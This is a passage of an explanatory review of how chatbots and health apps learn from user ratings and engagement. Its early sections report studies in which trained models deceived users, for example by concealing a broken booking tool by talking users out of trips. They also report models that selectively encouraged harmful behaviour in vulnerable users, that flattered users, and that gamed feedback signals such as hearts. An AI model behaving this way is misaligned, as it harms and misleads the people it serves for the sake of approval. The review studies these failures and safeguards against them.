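| Booking a ticket with a faulty tool | No mention of the fault | Report a successful booking, or talk the user out of the trip |
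| Advice on whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | A pleasant experience soon afterwards | Leave out the risks, so that more users tried it |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, so it was not limited to one small model.

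At first, every simulated user in the therapy-like setting rewarded encouragement. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic, since many people in such a conversation would value a difficult truth. They therefore divided the users into two groups. Users whose background notes described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot rewarded harmful encouragement, while those described as independent rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were in the vulnerable group, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while advising everyone else properly. It still did so when the notes did not call anyone gullible, because other details distinguished the groups.

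A hypothetical example shows why a system learns to single out such a small group during training. Suppose 90% of vulnerable users approve of harmful encouragement and 30% approve of sound advice, while 10% of other users approve of harmful encouragement and 80% approve of sound advice.

| What the model does | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 79.0% |
| Encourages everyone | 11.6% |
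| Encourages only the vulnerable 2% | 80.2% |

The developers would see approval rise by 1.2 percentage points, which looks like a modest improvement. Someone who read 100 random conversations would find about two harmful ones. A contextual bandit also treats people differently, but only by varying which exercise it chooses from its list.

#### Safeguards and standard tests

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm in two ways. They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, but the model still learned to encourage harmful urges, even when the safety examples made up as much as 75% of the data. They also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. They tried several versions of this filter, including one that used a list of written principles and one that scored harm from 1 to 5. Filtering often reduced the harm, though no version was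 clearly best.

In the booking setting, the filter blocked some ways of earning approval, but training still rewarded the model for finding others. The model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, which the filter could recognise, and instead raised doubts about whether the user should travel at all. A user would eventually discover a missing ticket, but might never realise that the chatbot had talked them out of a trip because its booking tool was broken.

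Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often changed little or not at all after training, even when every simulated user had rewarded bad behaviour. When 2% of users were in the vulnerable group, the trained model's scores matched the original's. Adding safety examples improved the scores without making the therapy-like conversations much safer. General tests rarely contain the personal details that set off the behaviour. A wellbeing company would therefore need to test its chatbot on conversations like those of its own most vulnerable users.

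The model's written reasoning was little help either. When the researchers had it reason before replying, it almost always justified harmful encouragement by appealing to the user's wellbeing.

### Evidence from real ratings

The simulated users rewarded harmful replies because of the researchers' instructions. The experiment therefore shows the effect of training on such feedback, but not how many real people would give it. Real users might also rate inconsistently, talk to a friend, or delete the app. The simulated conversations lasted only one or two exchanges.

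In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined users' ratings of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They used an automated classifier to find conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or take over personal decisions, for example by scripting every message to a romantic partner. In a sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of such effects had a higher share of thumbs up than average.

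Approval ratings were well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's words or judgements and showed signs of regret. But ratings were above average when users had adopted false beliefs, which most of them still held. People can mark down only the harm they notice, so a system trained on their ratings would learn to avoid causing regret more readily than to avoid misleading them.

Severe problems were rare. The most common, a distorted view of reality, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations in a separate sample of 1.5 million. The ratings also come from people who chose to give them, and they don't show how the same person would have rated a more careful reply. Perhaps people who bring personal troubles to a chatbot are more grateful for any answer.

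Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model they had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Such models predict which replies people prefer and supply the reward in training. For each of 360 prompts designed to invite bad answers, they generated 32 replies and picked the one the preference model scored highest. The rate of disempowering replies did not rise substantially, so the preference model did not share the raw ratings' apparent bias towards them, but the rate did not fall substantially either.

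### Training on heart reactions at Meta

Meta has trained a chatbot on real users' approval and tested it on the public. Users of its Meta AI app can press and hold a reply to add a heart, which they do for about one message in 1,000. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, chose hearts as a reward partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. They trained a model on a million replies to predict the chance of a heart. Replies without a heart counted as 0, so this reward treated silence as failure, a weakness described earlier.

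The team then trained three versions of a larger model. The weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) were the same for all three, and only the weight on hearts differed. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million replies | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | – | – | 0.72% |
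| 0.1 | 1,097 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 1,280 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 9.7% gain is less certain, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user can send many prompts.

The goodbyes show how a sensible signal went wrong. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to have one. The model learned to say goodbye whether or not the conversation had gone well. When one user typed gibberish, the version with the highest weight on hearts said goodbye repeatedly. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The stress app could likewise ask fewer questions such as "What did your manager actually say?", which may be the most useful reply but leaves the conversation unfinished.

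The companion apps in the last section discouraged users from leaving, whereas training on hearts led this model to send them away. Both tactics exploit whatever the chosen signal counts.

Replies that scored well on hearts also tended to score well on helpfulness, so hearts carried some information about quality. Helpfulness still fell, because training towards hearts limited how much training could improve it directly. The most visible change was a more cheerful tone. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, the uses closest to a wellbeing chatbot. Han and colleagues did not measure whether the people in those conversations were better off.

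### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI describes this signal as often useful, since a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. But its early assessment was that this and other changes, including some to the chatbot's memory, had together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The thumbs data was therefore probably one cause among several. OpenAI reports no result for the same update without the thumbs reward, so we can't tell how much of the problem that reward caused.

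The review before launch had a similar weakness. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, and their ratings, choices between replies and usage were good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and released the update because users liked it. A company that both trains and tests a model on approval can't find out where approval differs from benefit.

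OpenAI has since said that it will let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user tests look good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction more weight. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction would help with advice that users soon regret, but less with advice that leaves them satisfied and mistaken.

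### Experiments on sycophantic advice

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's users had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 US participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot endorsed the actions of half the participants and disapproved of the actions of the rest. On 7-point scales, those who received endorsement scored about one point higher on believing they were in the right, and half a point lower on willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the replies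 about 9% higher for quality and were 13% more inclined to use the chatbot again for similar questions.

In the other two experiments, participants read a reply to an imaginary conflict, then wrote to the other person involved. Of those who read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who read an endorsing one. Describing the reply as coming from a person or an AI made no significant difference to participants' judgements or willingness to make amends.

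These comparisons probably overstate the effect of flattery. According to the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers instructed the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable. Some of the difference may therefore exist because criticism made people more apologetic, rather than because flattery made them less so.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one that offered several perspectives without taking sides, and found smaller effects. In a three-week study of 1,364 people, users of the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale), though they spent as much time with other people.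 The gap between their willingness to seek advice from the chatbot and from friends and family was also 0.37 points narrower. In a separate study of 1,099 people, participants were no more likely to blame the other person in a conflict after one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot than after one with the neutral chatbot.

The same people found the sycophantic conversations more helpful and felt better straight after them. A wellbeing app that learned from either a helpfulness rating or an immediate mood report would therefore have favoured the sycophantic chatbot. Only the answers to questions about life outside the app were worse for the sycophantic chatbot, and the difference was small enough that a company would need a large trial to detect it.

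People seem to discount some flattery. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) studied 1,500 participants across 30 kinds of decision. The sycophantic AI advice brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, which is evidence that such advice doesn't always make people more extreme. The researchers suggest that users allow for an average amount of flattery and still learn something from the advice. But users who recognise the flattery may still rate the advice highly.

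Warning people may not help much. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) compared three kinds of warning label with no label and found that the labels changed how people saw the chatbot but did not make its advice less influential.

### How developers train and test for this in 2026

Large developers now test for sycophancy directly and use other rewards besides approval. In October 2025, OpenAI published results from new tests of whether its models encourage unhealthy emotional dependence. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what to do in their own lives, 27% of which concerned health and wellness. An automated classifier found sycophancy in 9% of all the conversations and 25% of those about relationships. When users pushed back against Claude's first answer, the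 rate was 18%, twice the rate when they didn't.

Anthropic then invented relationship problems that included this kind of pressure. Claude produced two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against a written description of how it should behave. The reward in this part of the training therefore came from stated principles instead of the user's reaction. The thumbs buttons still supplied real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic. Anthropic had its newer models continue these conversations from partway through, which makes it harder for a model to change course. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor on relationship questions, as judged by a Claude model. Much else changed between the two models, so the new training may not explain the whole improvement.

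*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures effects on people as well as the text a model writes. Its experiments in the US, UK and India tracked changes in participants' beliefs and behaviour in three areas, including health. A test of this kind could catch a reply that looks harmless to a grader but still leads people to make a bad decision.

A wellbeing company that builds on one of these models can undo some of this work. It will probably want a warm tone. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that training for warmth raised the rate of wrong answers by about 8 percentage points, and by 11 when the prompt included the user's belief. Users of a stress app also tend to write when they are upset, and *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) found that emotional context makes models more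 sycophantic. A model that does well on neutral questions could therefore do worse in the app.

### The case for an opt-in wellbeing mode

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should offer at least one widely available mode that they train and test for long-term wellbeing instead of approval of the next reply. Users would opt in and choose whether the assistant acts as a "concierge" that does what they ask, a "collaborator" that thinks a problem through with them, or a "coach" that challenges them. The assistant would briefly explain any disagreement in terms of the user's own goals, and the user could overrule it.

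One example is someone who keeps asking whether a romantic interest is losing interest. "They're probably just busy" is a comforting and reasonable answer on any one evening, but repeated over several weeks it can delay an honest look at the relationship. Rating each reply separately would not penalise this.

Anderson and colleagues suggest several ways to reward better advice. The cheapest is to score each reply for features that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as inviting the user to consider another person's view. Developers could also train a model to predict the outcome from part of a conversation. The most expensive option is to follow users for days or weeks and favour the kinds of conversation that lead to less regret or greater clarity.

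#### Paternalism

Someone who wants sympathy after a bad day may resent an app that challenges them without being asked. Anderson and colleagues answer that users choose the mode and can leave it, but accept that defaults and labels can still steer people. There seems to be demand for such a choice. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three chatbots, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one and 45.4% with a neutral or challenging one.

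Letting people choose the mode largely answers the objection that the app is paternalistic, but it weakens the protection. Someone could choose the coach on Sunday and switch to the concierge on Tuesday, just as the coach questions their plan to skip a meeting, much as some HabitLab users drifted towards no intervention. The app could let people decide in advance that a change of mode takes effect the next day, but those who most want agreement may never opt in.

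#### Delayed measurement

Long-term outcomes arrive late and depend on much besides the chatbot, and measuring them requires asking personal questions. Anderson and colleagues accept this but reply that developers already optimise for measures that affect people's lives without checking the long-term results. They propose voluntary follow-ups that collect as little data as possible, used first to test models and, only once validated, to train them.

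That order is sensible because the training signals also have problems. Han and colleagues could predict hearts well but warn that long-term signals, such as whether users stay, are much harder to model. If developers reward replies that invite the user to consider another view, a model may learn to add "How might they see it?" to everything. Regret is also unreliable, since many of the Claude users who had adopted false beliefs expressed none. Follow-ups would need to cover things a flattered user can't easily misjudge, such as whether they went to the meeting or how often they argued with their partner that week.

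#### Commercial cost

A company that offers franker advice may lose customers to one that doesn't. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that revenue and retention targets favour quick satisfaction, but they don't answer this objection separately. The experiments suggest that the risk is real, since people were more inclined to return to the chatbot that endorsed them. An opt-in mode limits the loss to the users who choose it, but also gives the company a reason to hide the option in a menu. Anderson and colleagues propose that companies disclose what each mode optimises for, which would at least let outsiders check.

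Wellbeing apps that employers or health plans pay for may have better incentives, because these buyers can ask for symptom scores as well as user numbers. Few of the companies that make these apps can retrain a large language model, so they mostly rely on instructions and the design of the app. Anderson and colleagues doubt that this is enough when the underlying model has learned to seek approval. A small company can still avoid adding to the problem. The stress app, for example, could use ratings to choose among its vetted exercises, but keep those ratings out of the chatbot's training and out of the information the chatbot sees when it writes a reply.

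## Combining ratings, benefit and burden in one objective

An algorithm that learns only from ratings comes to favour pleasant exercises, and one that learns only from use comes to favour whatever brings people back. Designers can instead give the algorithm several signals, so that it weighs a gain on one against a loss on another. The formula they choose for combining the signals can matter as much as the signals. Combining signals doesn't fix problems in the underlying data, so if most users skip the rating question, most ratings will still be missing.

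### Weighted sums

The simplest method multiplies each signal *r*ₖ by a weight *w*ₖ and adds up the results. *MORL-A2C* (2026), a paper on recommending healthy food, writes it as

*R* = Σₖ *w*ₖ*r*ₖ.

Equal weights don't give the signals equal influence. Suppose the stress app puts acceptance and stress relief on scales from 0 to 1 and weights them equally. If the exercises differ by 0.5 in acceptance but only by 0.05 in stress relief, acceptance will determine nearly every choice.

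A weighted sum also can't choose some sensible compromises. Take three exercises with these invented scores:

| Exercise | Enjoyment | Usefulness | Sum with equal weights | Lower of the two | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided daydream | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Stretching | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Planning a hard conversation | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.2 | 0.18 |

With weight *w* on enjoyment and 1 − *w* on usefulness, the daydream scores 0.2 + 0.7*w*, the planning exercise scores 0.9 − 0.7*w*, and stretching always scores 0.5. At least one of the daydream and the planning exercise always scores 0.55 or more, so no choice of *w* selects stretching.

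That is no loss if only averages matter. An app that alternated between the daydream and the planning exercise would average 0.55 on both enjoyment and usefulness, which is better than assigning stretching every day. Stretching is the best choice only if every session has to be acceptable, for example because a user who hates one day's exercise won't come back the next. A designer who believes this could score each session by the lower of its two values or by their product, either of which would favour stretching.

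### Limits that the app must not cross

A designer could instead require every session to score at least 0.4 on both measures, which rules out everything except stretching. In general, a limit asks the algorithm to

maximise E(benefit) subject to E(burden) ≤ *c*,

where *c* is the most burden the designers will accept. No amount of expected benefit can buy a way past it, which suits safety rules and promises to users.

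The formula above limits the average burden, so an app could meet a limit of two prompts a day by sending none on Monday and four on Tuesday. A cap on each day's prompts prevents this, but the algorithm then has to plan when to use them. A plain bandit might use both by noon, even though the user is most stressed at three o'clock. A limit also doesn't penalise prompts that stay within it, so with a cap of two, the algorithm may send the second prompt even on a day when it would hardly help.

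### The cost of a prompt in Oralytics

The objective can instead subtract a penalty for each prompt. Gonzalez and colleagues tried to reduce burden in LowSalt4Life 2 by having the algorithm send reminders only when they were likely to get users to open the app. This avoids reminders that have no effect, but a reward based only on app opens still favours sending a reminder that barely raises the chance of an open. A penalty sets a minimum expected benefit that a prompt must exceed before the algorithm sends it.

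Oralytics, the toothbrushing app mentioned earlier, has the most fully documented price of this kind. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Design for an Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, define the reward at each of two daily decision points as

*R* = *Q* − *C*.

*Q* is brushing quality, the number of seconds spent brushing minus the seconds spent pressing too hard, up to a maximum of 180. The maximum stops the algorithm from encouraging people to brush for too long. *C* is zero if the app sends nothing. If it sends a prompt,

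*C* = *ξ*₁ · 1(*B̄* > 111 and *Ā* > 0.5) + *ξ*₂ · 1(*Ā* > 0.8),

where 1(…) equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. *B̄* is the user's average brushing quality over the past week, and *Ā* is roughly the share of decision points in that week when the app sent a prompt. Both averages give more weight to recent events: the latest decision point counts for about 11% and the one a week ago for about 4%. The first penalty therefore applies to people who already brush well and receive prompts more than half the time. The second applies to anyone who receives them more than 80% of the time.

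The penalty is there to improve brushing in the long run, so the team judged each version of the algorithm by *Q* alone. In theory, the app should send a prompt only if

immediate gain > future value without the prompt − future value with it.

A plain bandit treats the right-hand side as zero. A more complex algorithm could learn it, but the team expected to have too little data, with about 72 users and 140 decision points each. The penalty is a rough guess at the right-hand side. MiWaves made a similar adjustment for the later burden of its messages.

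To set *ξ*₁ and *ξ*₂, the team built simulated users from the records of 13 people who had used a sensor-equipped toothbrush without receiving any prompts. The team therefore had to assume how strongly users would respond to prompts. Simulated users became less responsive when they received too many, and recovered after a week if the app prompted them less. Each episode of excessive prompting reduced their responsiveness to 80% of its earlier level in the mildest version of the simulation and to zero in the harshest.

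The team tried values from 0 to 180 for both penalties and simulated each combination 100 times. In every version, brushing was worst with no penalty, both on average and for the user at the 25th percentile. The best settings added roughly 6 seconds of good brushing per session when users tired mildly and 12 when they tired severely. The team planned to use 100 for both penalties, a compromise between the best values for the average user and those for the weakest brushers.

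The penalty is large enough to act almost as a limit. If a prompt adds 15 seconds of good brushing for a frequently prompted user who already brushes well, the reward is 15 − 100 = −85. For someone over both thresholds, the penalty is 200, which is more than the reward for a perfect brushing session. The bandit can't reproduce such sudden steps because its model is linear, so it learns a gentler version in which prompts lose value as recent brushing and prompting increase.

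The simulated users tired of prompts under exactly the same conditions, with the same thresholds, that triggered the penalty. The simulations therefore show that a penalty helps if the designers have guessed correctly what wears people out, but they don't test whether that guess is correct.

Oralytics then used a tuned reward of this kind from September 2023 to July 2024. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, analysed data from 72 of its 79 participants to find out whether the algorithm had learned anything. They simulated the trial 500 times with prompts making no difference in a given situation, and compared the algorithm's estimates from the real trial with those from the simulations. It had learned to value evening prompts for people who had been brushing badly, had received few prompts and hadn't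 opened the app the day before. It had also learned to avoid morning prompts for people who brushed almost ideally and had received several. A third pattern, which had looked just as convincing on a graph, was probably due to chance.

The algorithm estimates how a prompt affects its reward, which includes the penalty. Its tendency not to prompt good brushers is therefore not evidence that prompts made them brush worse.

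### Separate objectives in an app for young people

Weights and penalties both require designers to decide how much of one objective to trade for another before they know what will result. Designers could instead keep the objectives separate, work out a range of good strategies, and choose among them afterwards. A strategy is Pareto optimal if no other does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. All three exercises in the earlier table meet this test. *MORL-A2C* notes that finding all the Pareto optimal strategies usually takes too much computing for large catalogues.

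*Balancing Stakeholder Needs in Adolescent mHealth Personalization Using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, applies the idea to Grow It!, a Dutch app that gives young people daily challenges to build coping skills. Young people want challenges that are fun and useful and take little time or effort. Clinicians want them to complete the challenges and practise a range of coping styles: distraction, problem solving, acceptance and seeking support.

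Li used data from 317 participants aged 16 to 25 in an earlier 25-day study. Reliably estimating the effect of each of the app's 103 challenges would have taken a lot of data, so Li sorted them into three groups by how difficult, enjoyable and useful users had found them. Each day, the algorithm uses the user's tiredness, free time and motivation to select a group and whether the challenge should come from the coping style the user has practised least. Its five separate rewards are enjoyment, perceived usefulness, completion, willingness to return, and variety.

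Li then simulated 1,000 users for 28 days under each strategy. Higher numbers are better throughout this selection of the results:

| Strategy | Challenges completed | Enjoyment (0–11) | Perceived usefulness (0–7) | Variety (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 66% | 4.36 | 2.53 | 0.74 |
| Completion only | 80% | 5.62 | 3.20 | 0.72 |
| Variety only | 62% | 3.79 | 2.05 | 0.88 |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 75% | 5.23 | 2.89 | 0.90 |
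| Clinicians' objectives first | 75% | 5.16 | 2.79 | 0.90 |
| User picks from up to three | 80% | 5.62 | 3.17 | 0.82 |

Strategies that raised fun also raised completion, so the expected conflict between them hardly appeared. The main conflict was with variety, because people were less likely to complete challenges from the coping styles they had practised least. Those may be the styles they most need to practise, or simply the ones that suit them least.

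Letting users pick was the only unmixed strategy in the thesis to improve on random choice for every outcome, including how well the challenges fitted the user's free time. Participants in the original study completed about 3 percentage points more challenges when they could change what the app suggested, so Li added a similar bonus for this strategy to the simulation. The bonus is a reasonable guess, but it accounts for part of the strategy's advantage over those that offer one challenge.

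The gains in enjoyment are also smaller than they look. An uncompleted challenge counted as zero, so anything that raised completion also raised the enjoyment score. Among completed challenges, letting users pick raised enjoyment by 6% and perceived usefulness by 3%, compared with 29% and 25% in the overall scores. The simulated users also came from the same data that trained the algorithm, which favours every trained strategy over the random one.

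The equal-weights strategy shows that equal weights can give rewards very unequal influence. Only the variety reward jumped from 0 to 1 depending on the algorithm's choice, while the others changed much less. As a result, the strategy chose the least-practised coping style in all 12 situations in the model.

Li's algorithm keeps the objectives separate but still misses the same compromises as a weighted sum, because it finds its strategies by solving the problem repeatedly with different weights. It would never offer the user a compromise like the stretching exercise. Its advantage is that people can compare the results before they choose a trade-off.

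### Experts' goals and smokers' beliefs

None of Li's five rewards measures whether a challenge teaches anything. In *Reinforcement learning for proposing smoking cessation activities that build competencies*, Albers, Neerincx and Brinkman (2025) included experts' judgement of this in the reward. They wanted a virtual coach to help people prepare to quit smoking, and suspected that smokers and experts disagree about what preparation requires. For example, exercise can make quitting easier, but smokers don't necessarily think so.

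Four smoking-cessation experts compared and rated 44 activities, such as tracking one's smoking or writing a motivational slogan. From these ratings, the team identified six competencies that the activities build, including practical skills, knowledge and motivation. A similar exercise with smokers produced nine competencies. The team also wrote nine short activities meant to persuade smokers that each of these nine competencies was useful.

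In the main study, 542 daily smokers received randomly chosen activities from a text-based coach called Mel in up to five sessions. They reported how useful they thought each competency was, and how much effort they had put into the last activity. The reward adds up the progress on each expert competency *j*:

*R* = Σⱼ min(contribution of the activity to *j* × effort, 1 − current level of *j*).

A muscle-relaxation exercise contributes 0.75, 1 and 0.44 to three of the competencies. For a smoker who puts in half the effort, these contributions fall to 0.38, 0.5 and 0.22. If the smoker has already fully built the second competency, the exercise's contribution to it adds nothing to the reward. The model rounds the other two contributions to 0.33 each, so the reward is 0.66.

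Multiplication suits this problem better than a weighted sum because an activity scores zero if smokers love it but learn nothing from it, or if it is excellent but nobody tries it. The cap stops the coach from repeating a favourite activity once it has had its intended effect.

Albers and colleagues used the data to simulate 1,000 smokers, and calculated how much of the expert competencies they would build in five activities under different rules:

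| How the coach chooses | Competencies built |
|---|---|
| At random | 54% |
| Activities likely to get the most effort | 56% |
| What the smoker still lacks, according to experts | 76% |
| What the smoker still lacks, plus the smoker's beliefs and energy | 89% |
| The same, plus planning ahead | 91% |

Choosing the activities smokers would put the most effort into was barely better than choosing at random. Smokers' beliefs became useful, adding 13 percentage points, once the coach also accounted for what smokers needed to learn. The persuasive activities shifted beliefs a little, but the algorithm never chose them, because an activity the smoker already considered useful was a better use of the session.

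These percentages were calculated with the formula, and nobody tested what the smokers had learned. If effort doesn't turn into competence as modelled, or the four experts were wrong about an activity, the 91% is wrong too. The participants were also paid for attending sessions, and only 349 of the 682 who started the first session completed the fifth. Some said they would definitely have quit an unpaid programme, and they would then have missed the remaining activities.

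### Engagement as a state to keep healthy

Engagement could enter the objective as a condition for everything else, something an app can run down or build up. Pulick, Carpenter and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions*, model it as a person's capacity to take part, *x*ₜ, which changes from day to day:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *a* *x*ₜ + *b* (if the app recommends an activity) + *c* (if the person does it) + noise.

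The number *a* sets how long the state lasts, and each activity has its own *b* and *c*. Being asked can be tiring, which makes *b* negative, while doing the activity can build confidence or cause fatigue, so *c* can have either sign. The chance that the person does a recommended activity is

*p* = 1/(1 + exp(−(*x*ₜ + *μ*))),

where *μ* is higher for easier activities.

In a made-up example with *a* = 0.5 and *μ* = 0, asking for a demanding exercise lowers the person's capacity by 1 point, and doing it restores 0.5. Suggesting a short motivating activity doesn't lower capacity, and doing it adds 1.5, but it has no direct health benefit. If the app asks for the demanding exercise every day, capacity settles at about −1.9 and the person does the exercise 13% of the time. If the app alternates between the two, the person does the demanding exercise on about 55% of the days it is suggested. Over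 100 days, that is about 28 demanding exercises instead of 13, with half as many requests for them. A plain bandit would never learn to alternate, because the motivating activity gives no immediate reward.

The reward in the model is

*R* = Σᵢ *ρ*ᵢ*d*ᵢ − *β*/(1 + exp(*x* − *β*₀)),

where *d*ᵢ is 1 if the person does activity *i*, *ρ*ᵢ is that activity's clinical value, and the second term is a penalty for low capacity. With *β* = 1 and *β*₀ = −2, raising capacity from −4 to −2 gains 0.38, but raising it from 0 to 2 gains only 0.10. The algorithm has a strong reason to stop people dropping out and little direct reason to make enthusiasts keener.

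Pulick and colleagues fitted the model to a workplace trial in which 16 people received prompts to stand up or take a short walk. In the fitted model, both prompts appeared somewhat tiring, the walk more so, and following them appeared to increase capacity. The team used these estimates to create 100 simulated patients and tested their algorithm on them over two simulated years. They measured regret, the value lost compared with a perfectly informed algorithm, on a scale where random choice scores about 1. Among the half of patients for whom each algorithm performed worst, average regret was 0.13 for their algorithm and 0.37 for the next best. For many of the other patients, always recommending the same activity worked about as well, so planning around engagement may make a large difference only for some people.

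The simulated patients were generated from the same equations the algorithm used, and the team did not test whether other equations would describe people better. The original trial also sent prompts hourly, while the simulation modelled time in days. In the simulation, the algorithm received each patient's capacity directly, but a real app would have to ask about it every day, which would add to the burden. The model also does not account for users who have learned the skill and no longer need the app. A designer would need to switch off the penalty for these users, or the algorithm would keep trying to re-engage them.

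### Who sets the weights

Professionals set almost all the numbers in these systems. Scientists decided when an Oralytics user had received too many prompts, and four experts determined what counted as progress towards quitting smoking. Pulick and colleagues leave the value of each activity and the penalty for disengagement to clinicians. Professionals should decide questions of fact and safety, such as what an exercise teaches or who should avoid it, but a clinician has no special knowledge of how much interruption a particular person should put up with for a slightly calmer evening.

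De Groot, de Vries and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting adolescents' mHealth needs*, analysed 4,833 written comments from 1,312 users of Grow It! aged 12 to 25 and found that the needs they mentioned varied with age, sex and education. A single set of weights for ratings, benefit and burden would suit some of these groups better than others.

Few users could say whether enjoyment should count for 0.35 or 0.45, but they can choose between "short and easy" and "harder, but tends to help more by evening". The stress app could ask this on Sunday for the week ahead. Asking before every exercise would risk the drift towards easier options seen in HabitLab. Opt-in wellbeing modes for chatbots carry the same risk. Users should still be able to refuse any single exercise without changing the week's plan.

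If a user asks for no more than one prompt a day, the app should treat this as a fixed limit. If burden were only a weighted term in the objective, the algorithm could exceed that limit whenever the predicted benefit was large enough. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* argues that researchers should report such burden constraints as part of the system they tested. Researchers should also report the weights, because changing them would change the advice the app gives the same person.

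## Whether learning from feedback improves health

Simulated users respond as their designers expect, so the gains described in the last section still need to be tested on real people. If a trial compares people who get messages chosen by an algorithm with people who get none, any difference could come from the messages themselves rather than how they were chosen. The comparison group should therefore get messages from the same set, picked at random or by fixed rules. A trial with no comparison group shows very little, because people often improve anyway.

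The table lists the main trials by the signal each algorithm learned from. StayWell is the text-message programme with the daily mood question. IntelliCare is a set of small mental health apps, and DIAMANTE is a texting programme that encourages people with diabetes and symptoms of depression to walk. The smoking trial is by Faro and colleagues.

| Trial | Sample | Reward | Comparison group | Effect on the reward | Effect on health |
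|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking messages | 1,487 smokers | Message ratings | Rules written by experts | Higher ratings in an earlier, smaller trial | 35% not smoking at six months, against 40%; not significant |
| StayWell | 1,121 adults | Daily mood ratings | Random messages, or the mood question alone | Not reported | No significant difference in depression or anxiety |
| IntelliCare | 301 adults with depression or anxiety | Use of the apps | No recommendations | 232 sessions, against 202 | No clear difference |
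| DIAMANTE | 168 adults with diabetes and depression symptoms | Daily steps | Random messages, or a weekly mood question | Up 19%, against 2% and 4% | Not reported, apart from steps |
| Small Steps pilot | 100 adults with depression | Engagement, with message ratings as an input | Random message styles, or educational links | No results yet | No results yet |

MiWaves and LowSalt4Life 2 are not in the table because neither has reported whether its learning algorithm changed cannabis use or salt intake.

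### StayWell and daily mood ratings

Arévalo Avalos and colleagues assigned StayWell's participants to three groups for 60 days. One group got only the daily mood question, with its reminders and replies. The other two, the random and adaptive groups, also got coping tips, such as ideas for planning enjoyable activities or handling relationships. For the random group, the software randomly picked one of three times of day and either one of six categories of tip or no tip. For the adaptive group, an algorithm made both choices with the aim of getting the highest mood rating three hours later. It fitted a separate model for each person and updated it every morning, using the day of the week, the person's average mood over the past week, and what it had sent recently.

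The main outcomes were scores on the PHQ-8 (the PHQ-9 without its question about suicidal thoughts) and the GAD-7, an anxiety questionnaire scored from 0 to 21. Of the 1,121 participants, 949 completed the final survey.

| | Depression, start | Depression, end | Fall | Anxiety, start | Anxiety, end | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive messages | 11.52 | 8.38 | 3.14 | 10.56 | 7.62 | 2.94 |
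| Random messages | 10.89 | 8.39 | 2.50 | 9.81 | 7.71 | 2.10 |
| Mood question only | 10.91 | 8.25 | 2.66 | 9.95 | 7.77 | 2.18 |

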